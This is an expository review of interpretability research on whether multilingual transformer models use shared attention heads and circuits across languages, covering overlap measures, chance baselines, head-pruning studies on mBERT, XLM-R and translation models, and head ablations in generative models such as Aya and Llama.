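# Circuits shared across languages in transformer language models: evidence from head pruning and circuit analysis

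## What it means for two languages to share a circuit

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. It handles Spanish and Korean with one set of weights, and its design reserves none of them for either language. Training determines what each part of the network does. The network may learn one procedure for both languages or a separate procedure for each, and nobody can tell which from the model's answers alone.

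*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests the multilingual model BLOOM-560M on indirect object identification in English and Chinese. In this task, the model reads a prompt such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every English prompt and in 95% of the Chinese ones. The two versions use different scripts, but the grammar relevant to the task is almost identical. This raises the question of whether the same parts of the network produce the answer in both languages.

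If English and Chinese share a circuit, training on English examples may also improve the model's answers in Chinese (cross-lingual transfer). Similarly, a repair made in one language may hold in the other, and damage done in one may carry over too.

### The parts of a transformer

BLOOM, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. A stack of layers updates this vector. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons, the MLP, transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's output and see how later computations change. After the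 last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

A circuit is the subset of heads, neurons and connections that causes the model's behaviour on a given task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a test for a proposed circuit. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is". The test runs the model on that phrase again, but every connection outside the proposed circuit carries the values it had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is faithful to the whole model. In the circuit for the name puzzle, which is among the best studied, some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a further group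 copies the name that remains.

A component is language-agnostic if it does the same job whatever the language of the text, and language-specific if it matters for one or a few languages but little for the others.

### Four grades of sharing

"English and Chinese share a circuit" can mean at least four things, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest sense of sharing a circuit is shared location, meaning that the same components matter in both languages. Researchers test this by scoring every head's importance in each language, for instance by switching the head off and recording the loss, and then comparing the two sets of scores. Similar scores don't show that a head has the same function in both languages. It could matter in English because it finds the subject and in Chinese for an unrelated reason.

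Shared role is the stronger claim that the components also do the same job. Researchers test it by looking at where a head's attention goes and which words its output makes more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this for the important heads in BLOOM and found that they divided the task in the same way in both languages, from spotting the duplicate to copying the name. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied verb agreement. Where two languages had a head in common among their 20 most important, they compared how much of its attention went to the subject pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. The average similarity was about 0.93. However, these three numbers describe a head only coarsely, so heads with rather different jobs could have similar scores.

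A head that does the same task in two languages might still represent its result differently in each, with "plural" pointing one way in the residual stream for English and another way for Spanish. That the languages share a signal is therefore a separate claim, which can be tested by comparing the directions in which the head's outputs vary in each language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied a head in Google's Gemma 2B that carries the number of the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. In both English and Spanish, the head's output varies mainly along the same direction, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. A single neuron in the MLP that follows responds to this signal and promotes verbs of the matching number in both languages.

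The strongest claim is that the signal is interchangeable, so that what the model computed in one language works when a researcher inserts it in the other. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the same direction turned plural verbs singular, and in both cases the model's other top guesses mostly stayed the same. This intervention is stronger evidence than a resemblance between circuits because it shows that the later parts of the model can use the English signal in a Spanish sentence. However, it tested only one grammatical contrast in two fairly close languages, and the model may also rely on other signals in Spanish.

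These grades order the evidence by strength, but meeting a stronger grade does not always imply meeting the weaker ones. For example, two language-specific heads could write the same signal, so the signal would transfer between languages even though the heads are in different locations. A shared signal also need not be neutral between languages, because the model may use English as a pivot and process other languages through English-like representations.

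### Similar circuits in separate models

All four claims concern one set of weights. This is easy to forget because models that share no weights can still be very similar inside. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small, which was trained on English, with a distilled version of CPM, which was trained on Chinese. The two models have the same architecture but were trained separately. Both solve the name puzzle by detecting the duplicate name, suppressing it and copying the other name. They differ in some minor details. GPT-2 has heads that suppress the names they attend to, whereas CPM has a head that suppresses the repeated name in a different way.

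The circuits in GPT-2 and CPM are similar but have no components in common, so retraining GPT-2 does not affect CPM. In a multilingual model, changing a shared head affects the model's behaviour in every language that depends on that head.

A head's number can't be used to match it with heads in other models. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the head that carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural is head 7 of layer 13 in Gemma 2B, head 3 of layer 19 in Gemma 2 2B and head 6 of layer 22 in Gemma 7B. Matching heads by layer and number would have suggested that the three models work differently. Gidi and colleagues therefore compare languages within one model at a time, then pool the similarity scores.

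GPT-2 and CPM learned the same algorithm separately, so a multilingual network could in principle contain two copies of it, one for each language. Finding the same algorithm in English and Chinese therefore doesn't prove that the two languages share a circuit. Researchers also have to check that the same heads carry it out in both languages.

### Measuring overlap

Overlap is the degree to which the components important in one language are also important in another. Researchers measure it by comparing either lists of important components or the components' importance scores.

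For lists the usual choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. For top-k overlap, a simpler measure, researchers rank the heads in each language, keep the best k (often 20), and count how many appear on both lists. The two measures can give quite different values for the same result. Two lists of 20 with 10 heads in common overlap by 50%, but they contain 30 distinct heads in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. When the circuits differ in size, some researchers also report the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. For three related text-editing tasks, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports Jaccard similarities of 0.36 to 0.42 and shares of around 0.60.

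Lists discard information, since a head in 21st place counts for nothing. Correlation keeps the scores of all the heads. If x and y are the scores of each head in the two languages, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where the sums run over all heads. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. In most tasks a handful of heads have large scores and the rest sit near zero, so the large ones dominate the result. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the heads' ranks. It is less sensitive to one extreme head, but it gives the order of hundreds of nearly irrelevant heads as much weight as the order at the top. Gidi and colleagues tried several measures on their data and found Spearman visibly noisier than Pearson, while Jaccard on the top 20 lost much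 of the gradation. They chose Pearson on absolute scores. That choice has a cost, because a head that promotes the right verb in one language and works against it in another then counts as agreement.

### What chance alone would give

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Suppose that two languages each yield a top-20 list, and that the lists are random. Each head on the first list has a chance of 20 in 1,024 of turning up on the second, so the expected number in common is

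20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4

If two lists of 20 heads were drawn at random, they would share no heads about two-thirds of the time and three or more less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore very unlikely to produce five shared heads, even though five is only a quarter of each list.

The chance baseline rises as the lists cover more of the model. According to *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024), a circuit with X% of the parameters overlaps a random circuit of the same size by X% on average. The Jaccard similarity of two random lists that each hold a fraction p of the components is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.01 for the top-20 lists. *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models* (Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues, 2022) compared subnetworks that each kept half of a model's weights, which gives a baseline of 0.33. A Jaccard similarity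 of 0.4 would be forty times chance for the top-20 lists but barely above chance for these subnetworks.

### Why beating chance is not enough

Some components matter for almost anything a model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the name puzzle and school science questions, in five models. When they used one standard method and built circuits from the top tenth of heads and MLPs for each example, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 expected for two random tenths of a model. Switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as switching off the task's own circuit.

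In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components (14 MLPs and three heads) that belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads is an attention sink, which sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the text is about. Such a head would presumably appear in the circuits for English, Chinese and Swahili alike, and its presence there would not be evidence of a common grammar.

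A cross-language score needs a better baseline than chance, such as the score between two different tasks in the same language. For the name puzzle in BLOOM, Zhang and colleagues measured a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between the English name puzzle and an English past-tense task. The case for sharing depends on the difference between these correlations. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the heads common to the two English tasks were also important in Chinese, and they suspect that these heads are generically important.

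How remarkable the sharing between two languages looks depends on the comparison task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the name puzzle and for a question about the colours of objects, both in English. The circuits had 25 heads in common, with four more only in the first and three only in the second, a Jaccard similarity of 25/32, or 78%. Merullo and colleagues argue that both tasks amount to finding a match in the text and copying the right word. Even extensive sharing between languages would look unremarkable next to a comparison task this similar, while almost any sharing would look impressive if the task were very different.

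The other comparison is between circuits found for the same task in the same language with different random seeds. We would not expect circuits from two languages to overlap more than these do. Only the seed for the circuit search should change, because head numbers don't correspond across separately pretrained models. Foroutan and colleagues reran their search and got overlaps of 92% to 99% depending on the task, well above what they saw between languages. Other methods are much less consistent. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for the name puzzle had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.53 from one seed to the next, although that was 205 times the chance level. Circuits also vary when a task is reworded. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average similarities between 0.30 and 0.66 for variants of a single task.

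Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a full scale of this kind in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*. Their components are experts, which are blocks of neurons, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. They compare the 128 most heavily used experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
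| One language, two halves of its data | 0.95 |
| Swahili, two different benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Spanish and French, same benchmark | 0.741 |
| Bengali, two different benchmarks | 0.67 |
| English and Chinese, same benchmark | 0.243 |
| Random choice of experts | 0.011 |

The overlap between the English and Chinese circuits is about 22 times chance and about a quarter of the ceiling, so a paper could present it as large or small. The Spanish and French circuits also resemble each other more closely than Bengali circuits from two different benchmarks do. A comparison that uses different tasks for different languages may therefore measure differences between the tasks rather than between the languages.

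Low overlap is just as easy to misread. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits found for one task in GPT-2 small under varying search settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and only seven in more than 80% of them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using rarer words for some and more common words for others. The circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a common core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two languages with different-looking circuits may likewise use one mechanism. Running the English circuit on Chinese text would test this.

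Two languages' subnetworks can overlap heavily without being fully interchangeable. Of the three tasks that Foroutan and colleagues studied, recognising names of people and places gave the most similar subnetworks across languages. Yet when they trained one language's subnetwork on another language's data, it never performed quite as well as the subnetwork found for that other language.

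## Head pruning in multilingual encoders and translation models

Researchers first looked for components shared between languages by removing attention heads. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and concerns encoders and translation models. An encoder processes a whole sentence at once, so its heads can copy information from later words as well as earlier ones. These studies repeatedly use two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. A translation model combines an encoder for the source sentence with a decoder that produces the translation word by word.

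### Gates and gradient scores

The methods come from work on single languages. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate ξ on each head. The gate is a number that multiplies the head's output before the layer adds the heads together:

attention output = Σ_h ξ_h · Att_h(x)

The model behaves as before when every gate is 1. Setting a gate to 0 removes its head without changing any weights. Michel and colleagues removed each head individually from an English-to-French translation model and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for four of those the score rose.

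A head that seems useless on its own may matter once others have gone, and nobody can test every combination of 96 heads. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by a gradient score:

I_h = E_x |∂L(x) / ∂ξ_h|

Here L(x) is the model's loss on example x, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate starts to close. One forward and backward pass gives the derivative for every head at once. Without the absolute value, examples where a head helps would cancel out examples where it hurts. Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked heads first. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, the English counterpart of mBERT, with no retraining and no noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

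Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, made the gates trainable. Each gate g has a probability of being closed, and training minimises

L = L_translation + λ Σ_h (1 − P(g_h = 0))

so keeping a head open adds a penalty of up to λ to the loss. A larger λ closes more gates. Starting from a finished English-to-Russian model, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads at a cost of 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, where the sentences are shorter, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, which probably helps to explain why so many more heads could go than in the experiments of Michel and colleagues.

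The heads that survived pruning longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to neighbouring words, and others linked verbs to their subjects or objects. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence, and separate models translating English into Russian, German and French each had a similar head. Every language has neighbouring words and rare words, so a multilingual model could plausibly use the same heads for these functions across languages. Voita and colleagues used only English input, so they did not test this.

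### One encoder for five source languages

In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) studied a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model has 96 attention heads in the encoder and 48 cross-attention heads, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. They tested it on TED talk sentences available in all five languages, so the content was the same in each.

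Their scoring method that needs less computation uses only the pattern of attention. One such measure counts a head as "confident" if it puts most of its attention on a single word. The same heads scored highest in all five languages. About 30% of the heads could be removed with little loss, and a ranking made for one language pair worked no better than a common ranking for all five. The difference between the two kinds of ranking was not statistically significant, although that doesn't prove they are equivalent.

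Backward selection requires more computation. Kim and colleagues removed the head whose loss reduced BLEU the least, retested all the remaining heads, and repeated this until none were left. For the encoder alone, this meant translating the development set thousands of times. Most of the important heads were again common to the five languages, with a few exceptions. One cross-attention head ranked last in importance for Korean but fairly high for the other four languages. Removing it raised the Korean score by 0.03 BLEU and lowered the others by up to 0.5. One encoder head was very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish.

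I expect a head's attention pattern to be more similar across languages than its effect on translation, because a head that always attends to the next word will do so in both Korean and French, whether or not the translation depends on its output.

The results from backward selection are therefore stronger evidence. The encoder results are also more informative than the cross-attention results, because the decoder always produces English.

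### Labelling and inference with mBERT and XLM-R

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, studied three tasks in which a model labels each word: part-of-speech tagging, recognising names, and slot filling (picking out details such as a date from a user's request). Each task covered nine languages. For every language, they fine-tuned a separate copy of mBERT or XLM-R, computed a gradient score for each head on held-out text, and compared the resulting head rankings using Spearman correlation.

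The correlations between languages ran from 0.86 to 0.98 across the three tasks in XLM-R and from 0.38 to 0.89 in mBERT, where the lowest values all involved Urdu in name recognition. The name datasets come from different projects and range from 800 training sentences in Japanese to 289,741 in Urdu. These differences may have lowered mBERT's Urdu correlations, but they can't be the whole explanation, because XLM-R had the same training data and its Urdu ranking correlated at 0.88 or more with every other language.

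Ma and colleagues do not report correlations between different tasks in the same language, so some of this agreement may come from heads that matter for every task.

Ma and colleagues then removed the heads that ranked lowest in the training language, up to 12 of them, and fine-tuned the model again. Part-of-speech tagging scores improved in 88 of 96 comparisons. When the model was trained on one language and tested on another, the average gain was 0.91 points for mBERT and 1.78 for XLM-R. When the training data included the test language, the gain was below 0.2. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning, because each pruned model's score is the best of up to 12 attempts, and some attempts would beat the full model by luck. But when Ma and colleagues removed random heads from mBERT and again kept the best attempt, most scores fell, so luck doesn't account for all of the gain.

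This experiment mainly tests the lowest-ranked heads. It shows that when a head can be removed with little effect in English, the same is often true in Hebrew or Urdu. This is a weaker result than showing that the languages depend on the same important heads. Removing the top-ranked heads gave less clear results. In part-of-speech tagging after training on English, it lowered the score by 22 points in Japanese but changed it by less than two points in the other seven languages.

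Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, removed heads at random to see how much attention capacity mBERT needs. Removing half the heads and retraining the model lowered accuracy on four English tasks by about 2% relative to the full model, a drop similar to BERT's. They also used XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its training examples are in English and its test examples are in many languages. Accuracy on XNLI fell by about 5% with half the heads removed. With 90% removed, it fell by 10% to 15%, compared with 7.5% on the English tasks.

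Languages with English-like word order and plenty of pretraining text were the least affected, and Turkish was among the most affected. These two traits mostly occur together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Removing heads from the bottom layers was especially harmful for Turkish and Swahili, while removing them from the top layers did more harm to languages like English. Budhraja and colleagues conclude that the bottom layers hold most of the information that mBERT uses across languages.

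Removing heads at random can't show which heads two languages share. The larger loss on XNLI suggests that transfer to other languages is more fragile than performance in English, but the retraining may also have contributed, because it used English examples and may have restored performance in English more than in Turkish.

### Five heads for resolving pronouns

Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, left the model intact and asked how much they could learn from a few of its heads. They used Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", for example, the reader has to work out whether "they" refers to the councillors or the demonstrators. The dataset has 3,961 such sentences in English, French, Japanese, Russian, Chinese and Portuguese.

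For each sentence, they recorded how strongly every head connects the pronoun with each of the two candidates. They trained a linear classifier on these numbers in one language and tested it in the others. Then, from the 384 heads in XLM-R Large, they picked the five with the largest average weights across all six languages and retrained the classifier on those five alone.

A classifier trained on English examples averaged 66.7% accuracy in the other languages with all the heads and 66.3% with the five common heads, where guessing would give 50%. Five random heads reached 63.9%, so this is not strong evidence for a small shared mechanism. An older method, which needs no training and counts which candidate gets more attention, gives better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% with all the heads to 65.6% with the five common heads, compared with 56.6% for random heads.

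Chinese was the exception, since a classifier trained on it did worse with the common heads than with random ones. But the dataset has only 16 Chinese sentences, so this is very weak evidence about Chinese. A more general problem is that Tikhonov and Ryabinin chose the five heads using all six languages, which favours heads that work in all of them. The classifier also shows only that these heads' attention contains information for resolving pronouns, not that XLM-R itself uses it.

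### Shapley values and interference

Adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its performance in the languages it already covers. Researchers call this interference and usually attribute it to a shortage of capacity, which more parameters would solve. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) proposed instead that some heads might specialise in one language and add noise when the model processes another, in which case removing them should help.

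The gradient score can't identify such heads because it is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. Held and Yang instead used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model has two heads. With only head A it scores 10, with only head B it scores 2, and with both it scores 6. With neither it scores 0. The Shapley value of a head is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the heads could join:

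| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | −4 |
| B, then A | 4 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | −1 |

The two values sum to 6, the full model's score. B is somewhat useful on its own, but its negative value means that it lowers the score on average. Removing A from the full model lowers the score by 4 and removing B raises it by 4, so a measure that ignored the sign would rate them as equally important.

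In general, if V(S) is the score of the model with only the heads in S switched on, and S is the set of heads that join before head h, then

φ_h = average over all orders of [V(S ∪ {h}) − V(S)]

Held and Yang applied this to XLM-R Base, which has 144 heads. An exact calculation would need 2^144 evaluations, so they sampled random orders for removing heads and took two shortcuts. They stopped each run once fewer than half the heads remained, so the values describe a head's effect when most of the model is still working. They also stopped sampling a head once it was very unlikely to be harmful, so the values of helpful heads are less precise than those of harmful ones.

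They fine-tuned the model only on English examples, then computed Shapley values for each of the 15 languages in XNLI, using 512 examples per language. The XNLI sentences are translations of one another, so differences in content can't explain differences between the languages. The Shapley values had high rank correlations between all the languages except Swahili.

The clearest difference was in head 5 of layer 6, which had a positive value in Swahili and a strongly negative one in the other 14 languages. In a Swahili example, it connected the endings of two forms of the verb "to live". Swahili also has the least XLM-R pretraining text of the 15 languages, so Held and Yang could not say whether its grammar or the shortage of data made it an outlier.

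Next they removed every head whose value was reliably negative, which was between four and nine heads depending on the language, without retraining. They also tried removing, for every language, the four heads that were harmful in English. The table gives XNLI accuracy in per cent.

| Language | All heads | Without heads harmful in that language | Without heads harmful in English |
|---|---|---|---|
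| English | 84.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| German | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 73.5 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Urdu | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Swahili | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in nearly every language, so the gain depends on which heads are removed. The English list worked as well on average as lists made for each language, so most of the harm came from heads that were harmful in almost every language. Held and Yang attribute much of the gain from the English list to removing head 5 of layer 6, which fits their account of a Swahili head that interferes with other languages. Yet removing the four heads on the English list lowered the Swahili score by only 0.1 points, so what that head does for Swahili rarely matters for this task.

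Part-of-speech tagging gave more uneven results. Seven of the 13 languages, including English, had no harmful heads, so a pruning list based on English would have been empty. The other six gained 3.4 points on average, mostly because of Chinese, whose score rose from 50.2% to 62.6% when 18 heads were pruned. Removing 18 random heads also raised the Chinese score, to 55.3%, so part of that gain doesn't depend on which heads are removed.

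Held and Yang also looked for language-agnostic heads by listing the 20 most valuable heads for XNLI in each language. Only two heads were on all 15 lists. Both seemed to match words in one sentence with near-synonyms in the other, which helps decide whether one sentence follows from the other in any language. Because a head had to be on every list, Swahili's unusual ranking could have excluded several, which may be why there were only two despite the high correlations. Fifteen random lists of 20 heads would almost never have even one in common.

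### Subnetworks of single weights

Foroutan and colleagues pruned individual weights in mBERT instead of whole heads. They trained the model on a task in one language, deleted the tenth of its weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to their pretrained values. After five rounds, half the weights were left. They repeated this for up to 11 languages on XNLI, named-entity recognition and predicting hidden words.

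The subnetworks overlapped substantially across languages, though less than between random seeds. For XNLI and named entity recognition, the overlap increased towards the top layers. For predicting hidden words, it increased up to the middle layers and then fell, perhaps because the top layers must produce words in a particular language.

Subnetworks transferred best between languages on XNLI. After training on Swahili data, the English subnetwork reached 66.4% in Swahili, compared with 66.1% for Swahili's own subnetwork and 59.6% for a random half of the weights. Transfer was poorer in named entity recognition, even though the languages' subnetworks overlapped more. In Chinese, the English subnetwork scored 76.9, compared with 79.3 for the Chinese one and 57.4 for a random one.

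Foroutan and colleagues suggest that recognising names requires knowledge specific to each language, such as the names of Chinese public figures. Short training may also have inflated the overlap. Each round of training on name recognition took fewer than 2,000 steps, compared with about 37,000 for XNLI and 100,000 for predicting hidden words. After so few steps, most weights would still be near their pretrained values, so pruning would remove mostly the same small weights in every language.

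The subnetworks were not very specific to a task either. When Foroutan and colleagues kept the language the same and trained a subnetwork on a different task, scores fell by less than two points on average. Some of what the languages share may therefore be weights that mBERT needs for any task. Transfer between languages became considerably worse when the researchers deleted 80% of the weights instead of half, which suggests that the smaller subnetworks had lost weights that several languages could use.

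### Roles and backup heads

Pruning measures how much a model relies on a head, but it can't show what the head does. Held and Yang had to inspect attention patterns to identify the two heads that match synonyms, and they note that researchers disagree about how far such patterns explain a model's behaviour.

Another head may also take over a removed head's function, and retraining makes this more likely. As Voita and colleagues closed more gates, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Held and Yang kept all the weights fixed because of a related finding in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) that many different subnetworks perform equally well once retrained.

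However, a model can compensate for disabled components even when its weights are fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a generative language model, another layer compensated within the same run. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for many individual heads in later layers, though the repair is incomplete.

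Shapley values solve part of this problem. If two heads are interchangeable, and the model scores 10 with either or both and 0 with neither, removing one doesn't change the score. Each head still has a Shapley value of 5, which comes entirely from cases where the other has already been removed. Held and Yang stopped each run after removing half the heads, so they sampled fewer of these cases and probably undervalued heads that others can replace.

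Backup heads can make a shared head look language-specific. Suppose one head tracks the subject in both English and Swahili, and a second head can replace it in English but not in Swahili. Removing the first head would then hurt performance only in Swahili.

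## Switching off attention heads in multilingual language models

The studies of encoders tested heads on narrow tasks such as labelling words. A generative language model, which writes text one token at a time, also has to choose an output language, find facts in long prompts and reason through several steps to an answer. Since 2025, several groups have switched off heads in generative models to test which of these abilities depend on the same heads in every language. Each group picks its heads with a different score, and the choice of score strongly affects which heads look important and how many of them look shared across languages.

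### Heads that help predict text

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, start from a direct definition of importance. The importance of head h in language c is the average rise in the model's loss when h is off:

I_c(h) = E_x [L(x with h off) − L(x)]

Here x is text in language c, and the loss L measures how badly the model predicts each next token. Aya-23-8B, a model that supports 23 languages, has 1,024 heads, so calculating this exactly would take 1,024 extra runs through the text of every language. Liu and colleagues approximate it with a gate m on each head, as in the earlier gradient scores. If the loss changes in a straight line as the gate closes, then

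L(gate at 0) ≈ L(gate at m) − m · ∂L/∂m

and the estimated rise in loss is −m · ∂L/∂m. This is positive when the derivative is negative, which means that closing the gate would make the predictions worse. Their score, LAHIS (Language Attention Head Importance Scores), keeps only these cases:

LAHIS_c(h) = E_x [ |m · ∂L/∂m| · 1(∂L/∂m < 0) ]

The last factor is 1 when the derivative is negative and 0 otherwise.

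Examples where a head raises the loss therefore count as zero instead of negative. If a head lowers the loss by 0.3 on half the examples and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, removing it would leave the average loss unchanged, but its score would be 0.15. The straight-line estimate can also be wrong when another head compensates as the gate closes. A high score is therefore a reason to test a head by switching it off, but it doesn't prove that the model depends on it.

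Liu and colleagues calculated the scores on Wikipedia text, using ten languages for each of Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and seven for Mistral-7B. In Aya, they took the top 4% of heads in each language and called the heads that appeared on all ten lists language-general. These were about 1% of the model's heads. In Llama, they took the top 19% in each language, and about 5% of the model's heads were language-general.

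To test them, they had both models summarise 500 news articles per language and compared the results with reference summaries using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Switching off the language-general heads lowered Aya's average score from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off as many random heads lowered it only to 77.7. Llama's average fell from 66.3 to 49.6, and random heads made no noticeable difference. (Liu and colleagues put Llama's loss at 19.2 points in their text, but their table gives 16.7.)

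The damage varied widely between languages. Aya lost 20.4 points in Indonesian but only 1.7 in Hindi, and Llama lost 32.7 in Vietnamese but 5.2 in Portuguese. A head can rank near the top for predicting Hindi text and still matter little for summarising a Hindi article.

For each language, Liu and colleagues then took the top 2% of heads, leaving out the language-general ones, and called these language-specific. They measured the effect of removing these heads by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In Aya, removing the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1, while removing random heads raised it to 8.94. Removing the English heads raised perplexity on English text from 8.18 to 9.57. English had the smallest proportional rise in all three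 models, perhaps because the models have more heads that can do the same work in English.

The label "language-specific" is loose here, because a head counts as language-general only if it is on every list. A head that matters in nine of the ten languages could still count as specific to each of the nine. A better test is to remove one language's heads and measure perplexity in all the others. Liu and colleagues did this and found that, for almost every language, perplexity rose most when that language's own heads were removed.

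Some of these heads interfere with other languages. Mistral often summarises non-English articles in English, and it used the right language for only 35% of Vietnamese articles and 67% of Spanish ones. With a small set of English heads switched off, it used the right language every time. The BERTScore for Vietnamese rose from 50.2 to 80.3. In Japanese, where 99% of the summaries were already in the right language, the score stayed at 81.5. The Vietnamese score therefore probably rose because the model wrote in Vietnamese rather than because it understood the articles better.

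### Heads that copy from the prompt

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, look instead for heads that copy information from the prompt. They hide a sentence (the "needle") in a long text made from Wikipedia articles and ask a question that the sentence answers. One needle, for example, recommends an espresso and a stroll through Chaoyang Park as the best way to spend time in Beijing.

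A head earns credit when the model writes a token from the needle and the head's strongest attention is on that same token in the prompt. With N tokens in the needle, its retrieval score is

RS_h = (1/N) · (number of output tokens for which h earns credit)

If the needle has 20 tokens and a head points to the right one five times, the head scores 0.25. Patel and colleagues average the score over 600 combinations of needle, text length and position, and call a head a retrieval head if the average is at least 0.01. This is a low threshold, since a head meets it by helping to copy one token of a 20-token needle in one run out of five.

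They repeated the test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. The percentages below are shares of the heads that passed in at least one language.

| Number of languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 117 (57.6%) | 84 (45.9%) | 88 (41.5%) |
| Two to four | 59 (29.1%) | 77 (42.1%) | 69 (32.5%) |
| One only | 27 (13.3%) | 22 (12.0%) | 55 (25.9%) |
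| Retrieval heads, out of all heads | 203 of 784 | 183 of 1,024 | 212 of 1,024 |

Chance can't explain this much sharing. Even if all five lists for Qwen had 203 heads, random lists of that length would have only about one head in common. The result is also more informative than a shared loss score, because a head on all five lists attends to the token being copied in all five languages. But copying a token requires little knowledge of grammar or vocabulary, so it is one of the easiest functions for languages to share.

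Most of Phi's single-language heads were specific to English. Patel and colleagues suggest that models share more heads across languages when they train on more non-English text. The three models fit this explanation if we count tokens. By their estimates, Llama was trained on about 750 billion non-English tokens and Phi on about 340 billion (10% of 3.4 trillion). The models don't fit if we use proportions, since only about 5% of Llama's training text was non-English, compared with about 10% of Phi's. The models also differ in size and later training, so comparing three of them can't show whether non-English text explains the difference in sharing.

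### Heads that connect two languages

Patel and colleagues then put the needle and the surrounding text in English and had the model answer in another language. For answers in English, they used Chinese source text. When the model writes the German "abends", a head now earns credit if its strongest attention is on the English "evening". They call a head that scores at least 0.01 on this test a retrieval-transition head.

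The words no longer match exactly, so a second language model has to match each output token to its source token. A human annotator checked these links for 1,644 pieces of Chinese words and found 67% of them correct. However, replacing the aligning model with GPT-4.1 left the 25 highest-scoring heads unchanged for English and changed only two for Chinese.

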